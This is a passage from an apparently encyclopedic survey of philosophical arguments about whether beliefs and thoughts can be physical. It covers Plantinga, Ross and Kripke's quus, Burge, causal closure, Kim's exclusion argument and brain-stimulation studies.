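The second premise is also doubtful. Nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a chair, but few people conclude that chairs have a non-physical property. Bealer could answer that being intentional, unlike being a chair, is a natural property. A materialist can keep the comparison with chairs by denying that everything we call intentional shares one natural property.

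### Plantinga on Proust and L'Amour

Plantinga (2006), in *Against Materialism*, asks how a group of neurons could be the belief that Marcel Proust is a more subtle writer than Louis L'Amour, who wrote Westerns. His argument runs:

1. If materialism is true, this belief is an event or structure in somebody's nervous system.
2. The belief has a content, namely that Proust is more subtle than L'Amour.
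3. No event or structure in a nervous system can have such a content.
4. So if materialism is true, nobody has this belief.
5. Some people do have it.
6. So materialism is false.

The third premise draws on Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked around inside would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Plantinga says that scientists could likewise measure every connection and rate of firing in a brain without finding any content. He thinks he can *see* that neurons cannot produce content, much as he can see that the number seven cannot weigh five pounds. His argument does not rest only on ignorance of how neurons would do it, since he also does not know how the retina turns light into a signal, yet is sure that it does.

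He grants that a physical state can indicate something, but points out that no part of a thermostat believes that the room is cold. He also grants that a computer disk can store the sentence "Naturalism is all the rage these days", but says that it has this content only because people assign it, whereas neurons would need original content, which does not depend on anyone assigning it.

Plantinga may be mistaking a failure to see how neurons could have content for an insight that they cannot. He discusses this kind of mistake himself and thinks people are less likely to make it than the reverse one, of thinking something possible because they see nothing against it, but he gives no reason for this. The number seven cannot weigh anything because it has no mass, but there is no equally clear reason why neurons cannot have content. Horowitz argues in *Plantinga on Materialism and Intentionality*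 that we have no reason to think that physical interactions could not determine what a state is about.

Leibniz's mill argument also proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a visitor walks around inside an enlarged frog's brain and reaches the cells that respond to flies. He couldn't learn that they indicate flies by looking at them; he would have to go outside and watch what sets them off. Plantinga accepts that such cells are fly detectors, so he should accept that a state can carry information nobody could discover by looking inside the machine. The content of a belief might likewise depend on its causes, its history and how the rest of the person uses it.

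Plantinga could reply that these relations don't help, because we understand how a regular cause makes something an indicator but not how any set of causes could make something a belief about Proust. This is a fair description of current theories, which work best for simple states like a frog's and explain little about thoughts on literature. But they do explain, at least in outline, how a frog's state could represent food and be wrong about it, whereas nobody has even an outline of how a number could weigh five pounds. Plantinga's intuition therefore looks more like a response to how much is still unexplained than an insight into what matter can do.

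Peter van Inwagen, who thinks people are material, objects that an immaterial thinker is just as mysterious as a material one. We cannot form a mental image of *anything* thinking, he says, but we notice this more easily with physical things because we can picture what else they do. Plantinga replies that mental images are irrelevant. Nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides well enough to tell it from one with 100, yet such figures are possible. He claims to see that a material thing cannot think, and says he has no similar insight about immaterial things.

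He adds that a soul has no parts, so its thinking does not result from interactions between parts. An electron has a negative charge without any mechanism that gives it one, and he believes a soul thinks in the same immediate way. He does not explain why a soul's thought is about Proust and not Balzac, and claims only that no explanation is needed.

If thinking can be basic in this way, it is unclear why a brain could not have it as a basic property. Plantinga says that a material thing could think only through the activity of its parts. But emergentists, whom Melnyk describes in *Materialism*, hold that material systems of the right complexity acquire mental properties because of fundamental laws that physics does not explain. This view is a form of dualism about properties that does not require souls.

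### Ross on plus and quus

Suppose that Ana's rain gauge collects 68 millimetres in one month and 57 in the next, and she adds the figures to get 125. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues that no physical process could be what she has just done:

1. Some thinking, such as adding, is determinate. Even in a single case, a person who adds is carrying out that function and no function incompatible with it.
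2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So this thinking is not wholly a physical process.

The second premise relies on an example that Saul Kripke published in 1982. Kripke defined a function called *quus*, which he wrote as ⊕:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
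| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If a calculator breaks before anyone enters a number above 56, every answer it gave fits quus as well as plus. An engineer could open it and work out that it would have given 125 for Ana's sum, which rules out quus as Kripke defined it. But other such functions differ from addition only in cases no machine will ever reach. One of Ross's examples gives x + y for the first 10⁴⁰ years and x + y + 1 after that.

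Asking what a calculator would do if it had unlimited memory and never wore out doesn't settle which function it computes, because engineers could extend it to continue addition or to continue a different function that matches addition on every sum it can now do. If it shows an error message when a sum has too many digits, it may be failing to add, or it may be correctly computing a function whose value there is an error message. The designer can say which, but only by telling us what he had in mind.

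Kripke raised the same doubt about people, and considered the sceptical conclusion that there is no fact about whether someone means plus or quus. Ross concludes instead that the machine doesn't add, and only simulates adding, "the way puppets walk". He argues that people do add, so they must be more than physical objects.

He supports the first premise by considering what valid reasoning requires. For example, Ana might reason that if it rains the match will be off, that it will rain, and that the match will therefore be off. Her reasoning is valid only if it has a form that could never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, even in cases she will never think about. If it were indeterminate between that form and an invalid one, it would not be valid.

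Ross thinks that people cannot deny having determinate thoughts without having one. He argues that anyone who says people only approximate adding and valid reasoning, as real doors only approximate perfect rectangles, must know what adding is, and that defining addition is itself a determinate thought.

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument against several critics, including Peter Dillard and Paul Churchland. One objection is that Kripke's example only limits what an observer can find out. Perhaps the calculator really does add, although its answers can't prove it. Ross rejects this, holding that the indeterminacy is in the machine, because all the physical facts about it, including those nobody knows, fit incompatible functions equally well.

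That is a good answer if the physical facts leave the matter open. But it raises the question of what makes Ana's own thought a case of adding. She will never add numbers with a trillion digits. Everything that goes through her mind as she writes 125 could be the same if she were following a rule that differed from addition only for such numbers. An immaterial process would face the same problem, since it too would happen once and have one result. In saying that the whole function is present in a single act of understanding, Ross asserts that thought is determinate but doesn't explain how being immaterial makes it so. Even if his reply to the sceptic succeeds, it shows only that some of our thoughts are determinate.

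The second premise also applies to the rest of nature. A stone that falls freely from rest covers a distance of ½gt² in time t. Ross accepts that its fall fits some incompatible function just as well. Yet most people think that the stone follows the familiar law rather than a rival that will diverge from it in 10⁴⁰ years. Bealer's distinction could justify this view if the familiar law is natural and its rival is artificial. A materialist can then say that addition is natural and quus is not, so a calculator whose behaviour fits both is adding. Ross would object that preferring one description does not give the machine a determinate form. But if he is right, no physical thing follows one exact mathematical law rather than its artificial rivals, and many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that calculators add.

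It is unclear how much of Ana's mental life the argument covers. Her belief that it will rain may not settle whether a fine mist counts as rain, and interpretationists already accept that beliefs can be indeterminate. Ross thinks the argument extends to asserting, hoping and wanting, because each has a general form that someone else could share, but he admits that this extension is harder to make convincing. Even if he is right about arithmetic and logic, Ana's desire to stay dry might be entirely physical.

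### Burge on thoughts and neural events

In "Modest Dualism", a chapter of *The Waning of Materialism*, a collection that Koons and Bealer edited (2010), Tyler Burge says that his older argument against token identity, from cases like the one about arthritis, still seems to him decisive. Applied to Ana, it comes down to this:

1. The neural event that occurs when Ana thinks that it will rain could have had a different content, as it would on Twin Earth.
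2. Ana's thought could not have had a different content.
3. So the neural event is not Ana's thought.

David questions the second premise. Burge answers by appealing to scientific practice. Psychologists explain what people do by what their thoughts represent, so they identify thoughts by their contents, whereas physiologists can identify a neural event without knowing about its distant causes. Burge holds that such explanations are our best guide to what things exist and what their natures are.

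This makes the premise more plausible but does not prove it. A bank identifies a coin by its value and a metallurgist by its metal, but it doesn't follow that someone holding the coin is holding two objects. Burge could say that there are two, as he does of a statue and its marble. The same marble could have been made into a different statue, so the statue is not identical with the marble.

But the statue is material, because marble composes it. So even if Burge has shown that Ana's belief is not identical to her neural state, neurons might still compose or realise the belief, since neither relation requires identity. If the role of Ana's belief includes connections with actual rain, her neural state plays that role on Earth but would not have played it on Twin Earth. A materialist who accepts realisation can therefore accept Burge's argument.

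Burge recognises that composition is a separate question. He calls *compositional materialism*, the view that physical things compose mental ones, the least implausible form of materialism, but sees no good reason to believe it. Nobody perceives a thought as a material thing, the way people perceive planets and salt crystals. Psychologists explain some thoughts by the reasons for them, and the natural sciences have no similar explanations. Researchers have matched firing in the retina to patterns of light, and some lines of neurons to edges that a person sees, but they have not seriously begun to find such correlations for thoughts like Ana's.

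Bernard Kobes (2010), in *Burge's Dualism*, suggests a test for whether neurons compose thoughts. He imagines an archangel who is a brilliant mathematician and knows all the fundamental physical facts. If the archangel could identify the neural event underlying Ana's thought as an important cause before considering what she thinks, then neurons might compose the thought. If he could identify the neural activity only after working out what she thinks, Kobes would conclude that neurons do not compose the thought.

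Burge doubts that failing this test would refute compositional materialism. He suspects that even an archangel would need biology to pick out the physical parts of living things, yet physical parts certainly compose them. He thinks it matters more whether neural causes correspond to psychological ones. Suppose Ana's belief that it will rain causes her to conclude that the match will be cancelled. If neural events compose both thoughts, those that compose the first should help to explain those that compose the second, just as the behaviour of molecules explains how a crystal grows. Whether they do is an empirical question.

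Burge's case against composition is therefore mostly that nobody has established it. He notes that the brain activity that goes with a thought varies between people and within one person over time, but admits that this is compatible with composition. Soft materialists would also expect this variation. Melnyk thinks there is also indirect evidence for materialism. If anatomists had found only fluid inside the skull, for example, they would have had no plausible physical cause for complicated behaviour. Burge could reply that this shows the brain is important to thinking, but not that neurons compose thoughts.

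### From immaterial thoughts to an immaterial thinker

Even if a thought is immaterial, the thinker need not be. Bealer's argument, if sound, supports only the existence of non-physical properties, relations and laws. Burge's argument supports the existence of mental events that are not identical with neural ones. Burge also complains that Descartes distorted the subject by treating mind and body as two self-sufficient substances.

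Ross concludes that some thinking is not *wholly* physical, and he allows that such thinking may need a physical medium. Feser (2017) explains that the argument belongs to a tradition, from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, in which a human being is one substance with both bodily and non-bodily activities. Understanding is not bodily, but it normally needs sensation and imagination, which are. On this view the intellect survives death but can do little by itself, and Feser compares dying to a "full body amputation". This goes further than property dualism, because something would outlast the body. The claim that adding is not wholly physical does not establish such survival without additional premises.

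Only Plantinga argues directly that people are immaterial substances. His argument about Proust supports this only if a brain could not have thinking as a basic property. He also has a second argument, which is not about content:

1. Plantinga could go on existing while other cells replaced all the cells of his body within a microsecond and the old cells ceased to exist.
2. His body could not survive this, because the new cells would need time to become parts of it.
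3. If he were his body, he could not survive anything that his body could not.
4. So he is not his body.

Plantinga imagines reading the comics while the parts of his body are replaced. A materialist can reply that if the replacement destroyed his body, the reader at the end would be a copy of him, or that if he survived, his body did too. The argument also has little bearing on whether neurons realise beliefs. Plantinga himself points out that the new neurons could support his consciousness before they became parts of a body. They could equally realise his beliefs, including the one about Proust, even if he is not identical with anything made of cells.

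## Causal arguments against immaterial intentional states

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked René Descartes how a soul that only thinks could make a body move. She reasoned that a thing's movement depends on how hard and in what way something pushes it, and on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and only things that take up space have surfaces, but Descartes held that the soul takes up no space. If Ana's belief is immaterial, the same question arises about how it moves her hand to the umbrella.

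In *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2009), Descartes answered by comparing the soul's action on the body to weight. People used to think of a rock's weight as a separate thing that carried the rock downwards without touching it as a hand would. He wrote that they found this easy to conceive because they already had the idea of a soul moving a body and were misapplying it to rocks. Elisabeth pointed out that Descartes himself rejected this theory of weight, so it gave her no reason to think that an immaterial thing could move a body. She would sooner grant that the soul was material and extended. She also wondered why a soul that had nothing in common with the body should lose its ability to reason because of vapours in the body. Descartes replied that people understand the union of soul and body through everyday life, not by theorising, and that nobody can clearly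 conceive of the two as distinct and as united at the same time.

Descartes's reply explains very little, but Elisabeth's objection is also weaker than it was. It assumed that bodies move only when other bodies touch them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), Newton's physics allowed forces that did not work by impact, and his early followers listed mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. If nobody has to explain how the sun pulls the earth without touching it, a dualist can ask to be excused from explaining how the mind moves the body.

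### Which mind moves which hand

Jaegwon Kim raised a difficulty, which he called the *pairing problem*, that remains even if causes need not touch their effects. Suppose that two people fire guns at the same moment and two victims die. The first gun is the cause of the first death because it was pointing at that victim and a bullet travelled from one to the other. Now suppose that Ana and her neighbour both decide at the same moment to pick up an umbrella, and both their hands move. If their minds are souls outside space, neither soul is closer to Ana's hand or pointing at it, so it is unclear what makes her decision, and not his, the cause of her hand's movement. A dualist might say that Ana's soul is united with her body, but this explains nothing if being united with a body just means being able to move it.

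One reply is that each soul has a basic power to move one particular body. This is coherent, but no known physical power is like it. A magnet attracts any nearby iron, not one particular nail. Another reply is that souls have locations, which would require explaining what keeps two souls from being in the same place.

The pairing problem concerns souls, and *Recent Work on Mental Causation* describes it as a problem for substance dualists. If a belief's being about rain is a non-physical property of Ana's brain, that property is wherever her brain is, so it is clear whose hand it moves. Materialists therefore need a different argument against property dualism.

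### The closure argument

The philosopher David Papineau gives the best-known argument of this kind. Applied to Ana, it goes like this:

1. Her belief that it will rain has physical effects, such as the movement of her hand.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of beliefs do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So her belief is not separate from the physical cause of her hand's movement.

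The second premise is *causal closure*, Papineau's claim that every physical effect already has a sufficient physical cause. Elisabeth suspected that an immaterial thing *could not* move a body, but Papineau does not claim this. The argument does not apply to numbers, for example, which presumably have no physical effects.

Radioactive decay seems to be an exception to causal closure, because nothing determines when a particular atom will decay. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, allow for this by saying that prior physical conditions and laws determine physical events *so far as anything does*. Physics may fix only the chance that an event will happen, but an immaterial belief still could not affect the event, because it would have to change a chance that physics had already fixed. *Varieties of Causal Closure* adds the complication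 that if some quantum events are purely random, so that nothing determines even their chances, closure is only vacuously true of them.

### The evidence for closure

Papineau argues that the conservation of energy does not by itself establish the causal closure of the physical. Since the total amount of energy stays constant, an immaterial belief apparently could not add any. But many nineteenth-century scientists believed in a special "nervous energy", which the mind stored and then released in action. Such energy would be consistent with the law as long as the total stayed constant. Conservation implies only that any mental force would have to obey strict laws and could not arise spontaneously.

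Dualists also reply that energy stays constant only in a *closed* system, one that nothing outside acts on. If Ana's immaterial belief acts on her brain, her brain isn't closed, so extra energy there would not violate the law of conservation of energy.

Measuring energy would not show whether an immaterial belief helped cause Ana to lift her umbrella. Lifting a half-kilogram umbrella by one metre takes about 5 joules (0.5 × 9.8 × 1), all of which could come from the chemical energy in her muscles. An immaterial belief would need to supply only enough energy to make a few neurons fire, and nobody can measure the energy of a living brain precisely enough to detect such a small amount.

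The case for closure therefore depends on two inductive arguments, which Gibb summarises in *Physical Determinability*. The first is that forces that once seemed special, such as chemical forces, have turned out to consist of a few basic physical forces, so a mental force probably would too. The second is that if mental forces existed, physiologists should have found their effects. They have studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that ordinary physical forces cannot explain.

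Bishop, in *The Hidden Premise in the Causal Argument for Physicalism*, argues that this evidence shows much less than it seems to. Newton's first law describes how a body moves if no force acts on it, but not which forces exist. In Bishop's view, closure similarly describes what happens if nothing non-physical intervenes. Gravity is enough to bring a falling apple to the ground unless someone catches it. Likewise, physical causes may be enough to determine what an arm does unless a non-physical intention, such as an intention to vote, intervenes. The argument for physicalism therefore needs the further premise that nothing non-physical ever intervenes, which is what it was supposed to prove.

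Bishop is right that no law of physics includes this extra claim, but it is an exaggeration to say that the argument begs the question. Someone measuring how an apple falls can discover that a hand has caught it, because the apple stops. If intentions changed what neurons did, neurons would sometimes do things that the known forces alone would not produce, and physiologists could discover this without assuming anything about intentions. Bishop's objection is stronger as a criticism of how limited the evidence is. Much of the most precise work was on isolated cells, such as the giant nerve fibres of squid, where no belief about rain would have had any influence. It is reasonable to extrapolate that the cells in Ana's brain obey the same laws while she is deciding what to take with her, but the work on isolated cells did not test this.

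### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if there is no mental energy, closure does not strictly follow. Gibb identifies two further assumptions that Papineau needs:

- Nothing can *redistribute* energy or momentum without supplying some.
- Something non-physical could affect a physical system *only* by changing or redistributing its energy or momentum.

C. D. Broad seems to have rejected the assumption about redistribution, since he suggested that mental events prompt transfers of energy between physical events without transferring any themselves. E. J. Lowe rejected the other assumption. A physiologist who traced the causes of Ana's hand movement backwards would find a vast tree of neural events whose branches all happened to meet in that movement. According to Lowe, Ana's mental state explains why this is not a coincidence, although it doesn't act on any of the neurons. But a physical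 explanation might work equally well, for instance that years of practice have wired Ana's brain so that these events occur together.

Gibb proposes that mental events are *double preventers*, events that stop something from stopping something else. A person who holds back a guard dog lets a visitor reach the door without pushing the visitor. Similarly, Ana's decision might prevent one neural event from blocking another. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* also uses double prevention to argue that non-physical causes need not violate conservation laws. However, if the blocking event would have happened without the decision, then the decision seems to prevent something in Ana's brain that physical conditions alone would have produced. This is compatible with conservation, but physiologists have not found anomalies of this sort.

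Requiring only that physical events have sufficient physical causes also leaves a loophole about timing. Suppose Ana's brain state at 8:00 causes an immaterial belief at 8:01, which causes her hand to move at 8:02. The brain state is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, even though the immaterial belief was an essential link in the chain. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, rules this out by formulating closure to say that if a physical event has a cause *at a given time*, it has a physical cause at that time. Something physical must therefore also have been causing the movement at 8:01.

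Strengthening closure like this makes it harder to establish, because the evidence has to cover every moment in the process. *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* argues that standard formulations allow complex systems to acquire new properties with their own causal powers. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* goes further, arguing that some forms of dualism are consistent with even the strongest plausible closure principles. Papineau's argument is therefore best understood as showing that immaterial beliefs are unlikely, not impossible.

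### Beliefs without effects, and effects with two causes

A dualist who accepts closure can reject the first premise. *Epiphenomenalists* hold that mental states have physical causes but no physical effects. Thomas Huxley compared mental states to a locomotive's steam whistle, which is powered by the engine but does not affect its machinery. Leibniz avoided the argument by holding that God had arranged minds and bodies to stay synchronised without either affecting the other.

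Kim thinks we should not give up mental causation, because action, learning and reasoning all depend on it. People act only if their beliefs and desires move their limbs, learn from experience only if events around them cause beliefs, and reason only if one belief causes another. An epiphenomenalist could keep some of this, since brain events might still cause beliefs. But on this view, Ana's brain would produce her belief that it will rain and then her belief that the match will be off, and the first belief would not cause the second.

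Epiphenomenalism is also less plausible for beliefs than for sensations. One can try to imagine that the unpleasantness of a pain has no effects, and that the underlying brain state is what makes someone wince. It is harder to say what would make a state Ana's belief about rain if it never affected what she says, does or infers. Functionalists would say that such a state could not be a belief, because having those effects is part of being a belief.

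Another reply is to reject the third premise and accept that Ana's hand moves because of two separate causes, each sufficient. When two bullets from a firing squad reach a man's heart at once, each is enough to kill him, and the officer's order explains why they arrived together. Melnyk argues that if immaterial beliefs and brain events kept converging on the same effects, this would be one coincidence after another. But most dualists think that laws of nature link beliefs to brain states. If such a law guarantees that Ana has her belief whenever her brain is in a certain state, it is no coincidence that both are present. Her brain state would still have been enough to move her hand on its own, so the objection becomes one about parsimony, that the dualist has added a cause that explains nothing further.

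### Swinburne's argument from acting on beliefs

Richard Swinburne, a dualist, also starts from the assumption that beliefs and desires make people act. His reasoning, applied to Ana, is roughly this:

1. Ana's belief about where her umbrella is and her desire to have it cause her intention to fetch it, and the intention causes her legs to carry her to the hall.
2. Her legs would not move like this unless events in her brain made her muscles contract.
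3. So if her belief, desire and intention move her legs, they must do so by causing events in her brain.

A materialist can agree with every step and add that her belief, desire and intention are earlier events or states in her brain. The argument threatens closure only if beliefs are immaterial. Swinburne and Papineau thus share a premise but disagree about whether to give up closure or the immateriality of the mind.

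Swinburne also argues that nobody could have good evidence for epiphenomenalism. To show that intentions never cause movements, scientists would need to know when people have intentions, and they learn this from what people tell them. He thinks that such reports are evidence only if the intentions help to cause them. An epiphenomenalist can answer that a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm because the same change in pressure causes both. One brain state might likewise cause an intention and the report of it. But people have to observe storms independently to know that a barometer is reliable. An epiphenomenalist would need a similar check on reports of intentions, and every check that people could describe to one another would involve more reports.

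### Kim's exclusion argument

So far the target has been dualism. Kim's *exclusion argument* uses closure against soft materialists as well, because they deny that believing it will rain is the same property as being in a certain brain state. Suppose that Ana's belief about rain causes her to conclude that the match will be off. Call the neural state that underlies the belief N, and the one that underlies the conclusion C. Kim reasons as follows:

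1. Once Ana is in state C, she must have the conclusion, whatever happened beforehand.
2. So her belief about rain can cause the conclusion only by causing C, just as a person can get rid of a headache only by changing something in the brain.
3. N is already sufficient for C.
4. If the belief is distinct from N, then C has two sufficient causes at the same time.
5. But if an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at that time is also its cause, except in cases like the firing squad.
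6. So either the belief or N is not a cause of C. By closure, C must have a physical cause, so it is the belief that has to go.

One of Ana's beliefs would then follow the other without producing it, as each shadow of a moving car follows the last. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, this is the main argument against nonreductive physicalism. Kim concludes that physicalists should stop saying that mental properties are irreducible, not that beliefs do nothing. He thinks physicalists must accept closure and supervenience, and he sees no way to reject the exclusion principle in step 5.

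Davidson's token identity leaves only one cause, but it faces Kistler's problem of explaining how the fact that a belief is about rain could affect what it causes. If only its neural properties matter, Ana's belief is still a cause, but its content makes no difference to its effects, much as the meaning of a soprano's words makes no difference when her high note shatters a glass.

### Three replies for soft materialists

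The most direct reply is that a belief and the state that realises it do not compete as causes. If N realises Ana's belief, being in N is enough for her to have the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "weak" overdetermination, in contrast to the "strong" kind, in which the two causes are independent, as when two bullets hit the same person and either could have hit without the other. Similarly, when three hundred people stand in a road and stop the traffic, the crowd and the people are not competing causes. But if the belief adds nothing to N, it is natural to ask why we should say it has causal powers of its own. A soft materialist may answer that it doesn't need any, as long as it shares N's.

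Other philosophers think that the belief is the cause and N is not. They think a cause should be specific enough to produce the effect but no more specific than that. A pigeon that pecks at tiles of any shade of red pecks at a crimson tile because the tile is red, not because it is crimson. If the pigeon pecked only at crimson tiles, the tile's being crimson would be the cause. Similarly, if Ana would still have taken her umbrella had her belief involved slightly different neurons, then she took it because she believed it would rain, not because she was in exactly state N.

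This matches how people explain actions, but it does not show that beliefs are irreducible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* observes that a general cause may still be physical. The temperature of a gas, for example, is more general than the exact movements of its molecules but is still physical. Likewise, Ana's belief might be a general type of brain state that includes N and many similar states. Kim would also object that making a difference to an effect is not the same as *producing* it. He thinks that the problem concerns production, and that agency requires it. Those who favour difference-making doubt that causation involves anything more in psychology or most other sciences, so the dispute is partly about what a cause is.

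Another reply is that the exclusion argument would also rule out causes that we ordinarily accept. Hurricanes damage houses, and genes affect eye colour. But hurricanes consist of air molecules and genes consist of DNA, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the hurricane and the gene cause nothing. If every level of nature depended on a lower one, without end, the argument would imply that nothing causes anything. Kim answers that the argument applies only to properties that are both distinct from physical properties and irreducible to them. Biologists can specify what a gene does and show that stretches of DNA do it, so the gene has whatever causal powers the DNA has. This is a good answer for genes, but it also lets soft materialists defend the causal powers of beliefs, if beliefs can be reduced in the same way.

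### Why Kim thought that beliefs can be reduced

Kim thought that beliefs and desires have the causal powers of the neural states that realise them. In his *functional reduction*, which resembles Lewis's method, we define a mental state by its causal role and then find what fills that role. Suppose that a neural state N fills the role of a certain belief in Ana. Then her having the belief on this occasion is nothing more than her being in N, and this instance of the belief has exactly N's causal powers. A correlation between the belief and N would not be enough to show this, because both might be effects of something else.

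The reduction would also explain why N accompanies the belief that it will rain rather than some other belief. If Ana is in N, and N fills that belief's role in people like her, it follows from the definition that she believes it will rain.

Kim did not think that anyone could give a similar explanation of conscious qualities, such as what red looks like. Two people might sort tomatoes, stop at traffic lights and use the word "red" in the same way, even though one had the experience on seeing red that the other had on seeing green. If this is possible, what the experience is like cannot be defined by its causes and effects, so finding the state that has them would not explain it. Beliefs do not seem able to differ in this way. If someone infers, plans and talks exactly as a person who expects rain would, it is hard to see how she could really expect snow. In his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical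 World*, Kim wrote that he could not conceive of a physical duplicate of our world that had no intentionality.

His contrast depends on separating belief from consciousness, which neither Schwitzgebel nor the defenders of phenomenal intentionality do. If either is right, part of what it is to believe something would resist reduction along with the qualities of experience. Twin Earth raises a further difficulty, because Twin Ana's brain state would move her hand just as Ana's does, although their beliefs have different contents. If the role of Ana's belief includes a connection with real rain, N alone does not fill that role, and it is unclear what the connection adds to the movement of her hand. A functionalist could say that the connection matters when we explain actions more broadly, such as why Ana collects H₂O in her rain gauge and Twin Ana collects XYZ.

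If the reduction works, Kim's view of belief is closer to soft materialism than his argument against that position suggests, since he accepts that different neural states may realise the same belief. But he adds that a mental kind with very different realisers would lack the causal unity that scientists expect of a natural kind, whereas soft materialists usually think psychologists can still discover laws about such kinds. On both views, Ana's belief about rain can move her hand.

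### The argument from parsimony

Melnyk presents another argument for materialism that does not depend on closure. Brain imaging and other methods have revealed many correlations between mental and neural activity. He takes these as evidence that every type of mental state, including abstract thought, requires its own kind of brain activity. Materialists would expect this, because they think mental states are neural states or that neural states realise them. Dualists can also explain it, but only by adding basic laws that link brain states to immaterial ones.

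When two theories fit the same evidence, the simpler one may still be more credible. In 1857 Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world recently and made it look millions of years old. His hypothesis fits the rocks as well as ordinary geology does, but few people think it is equally likely. Melnyk measures simplicity by the number of basic kinds of thing and basic laws that a theory needs, and dualism needs more of both than physicalism does. This added complexity counts against epiphenomenalists too, although they accept closure.

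How much simpler materialism is than dualism depends on the laws that dualists propose. If they need a separate law for every possible belief, their theory is far more complex, since there is no limit to what Ana might believe. A single general law, on which any brain with the right organisation has a belief, would add much less complexity. Some philosophers, including Kim, also deny that identities explain correlations in the way that scientific hypotheses do. A materialist can answer that if Ana's belief is a brain state, there are no longer two things whose correlation needs explaining. But this is an advantage only if the identity is true, and parsimony is part of the argument for the identity.

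Burge would dispute the evidence itself, since he thinks researchers have hardly begun to find neural correlates for thoughts like Ana's. Parsimony also favours the simpler theory only when other things are equal. Plantinga and Ross deny that other things are equal here, because they hold that nothing physical could have the content that thoughts have. Only someone persuaded by their arguments would accept the additional laws as a way to explain something that materialists cannot.

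## What brain stimulation and recording show about belief

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on epilepsy patients while they were awake. He stimulated points on the cortex with an electrode and asked what they noticed, which helped him find the tissue that caused their seizures and spare the rest. Patients felt tingling, saw flashes of light or raised an arm. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a small number relived scenes from their past when he stimulated the temporal lobe. The scene stopped when he switched off the current and came back when he switched it on again. Penfield (1963) called these episodes "experiential responses". But in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he maintained that stimulating the cortex never made a patient believe or decide anything.

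The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, co-author of *The Immortal Mind* (2025), treats this as evidence that the mind is immaterial. In the online magazine Mind Matters (2021), he says that Penfield stimulated brains hundreds of thousands of times without ever producing abstract thought. Mind Matters (2025) concludes that intellect and will are powers of the soul, which the brain does not generate. Mind Matters (2026) discusses his related argument that seizures can cause emotions and memories but never make anyone do calculus.

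### Urges and false beliefs from an electrode

Egnor's argument depends on the premise that if brains produced beliefs, stimulating a single point would sometimes produce one. A reader quoted in Mind Matters replies that every task involves a network of areas, so one electrode could hardly activate the right combination. A seizure can make a pianist's fingers jerk but never makes them play a sonata, yet nobody concludes that her brain has no part in her playing. If Ana's belief about rain depends on the strengths of many connections, a burst of current is very unlikely to produce it.

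*How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience* describes a Stanford University project to map every effect, and every absence of an effect, that the neurologist Josef Parvizi had observed. Stimulating the networks involved in the most abstract thinking was the least likely to change anything patients could report. A materialist would expect this if a crude pulse cannot produce normal activity in those networks. Egnor would expect it too, so the result doesn't favour either view.

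Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead* attacks Egnor's conclusion but accepts his facts, agreeing that nobody had reported changing beliefs, desires or decisions by stimulating single points. In 2009, however, Michel Desmurget and his colleagues described seven patients whose brains they had stimulated during surgery:

| Area stimulated | Result |
|---|---|
| Right inferior parietal cortex | Strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot |
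| Left inferior parietal cortex | Intention to move the lips and to talk |
| Parietal areas, with a stronger current | Belief that they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity |
| Premotor cortex | Real movements of the mouth or limbs, which the patients firmly denied |

According to National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, the patients described what they felt as "will", "desire" or "wanting to" without prompting. One man wanted to lick his lips. When the current was stronger, he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" According to Discover, Desmurget thinks the stronger current may have spread to areas that simulate how a movement should unfold.

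Itzhak Fried had earlier found different effects when he stimulated the supplementary motor area, further forward in the brain. A weak current there gave people an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger one made the muscles contract, as *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* explains. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts this uncontrollable urge with the parietal patients' feeling of wanting to move.

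The parietal evidence comes from very few people. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* refers to four patients with parietal sites and notes that one had a tumour nearby, which might have reorganised the surrounding cortex. In the same study, magnetic pulses applied through the skull to healthy people's parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. But the pulses targeted a different area in most cases, came in shorter bursts, and were used to test for a feeling of movement, not an intention to move.

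A later experiment produced false beliefs in another way. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, surgical patients performed a task with their right hand and said "OK" if they were doing it correctly or "STOP" if the hand had stopped. Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but in eight of nine trials the patients went on saying "OK". When the researchers stopped the hand by stimulating the sensory cortex instead, patients noticed every time. Four more patients, who reported after the premotor stimulation ended, also said they had done the task correctly.

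It is debatable whether these are beliefs in the full sense. Someone who says "my hand moved" may only be describing how it felt, as people say that a straight stick in water looks bent. But the man who asked what he had said took it for granted that he had spoken. This state was false, he reasoned from it, and it combined with curiosity to make him ask a question, which is much of what functionalists require of a belief. A stronger test would be whether patients still insisted that they had moved after watching a video of their motionless hands.

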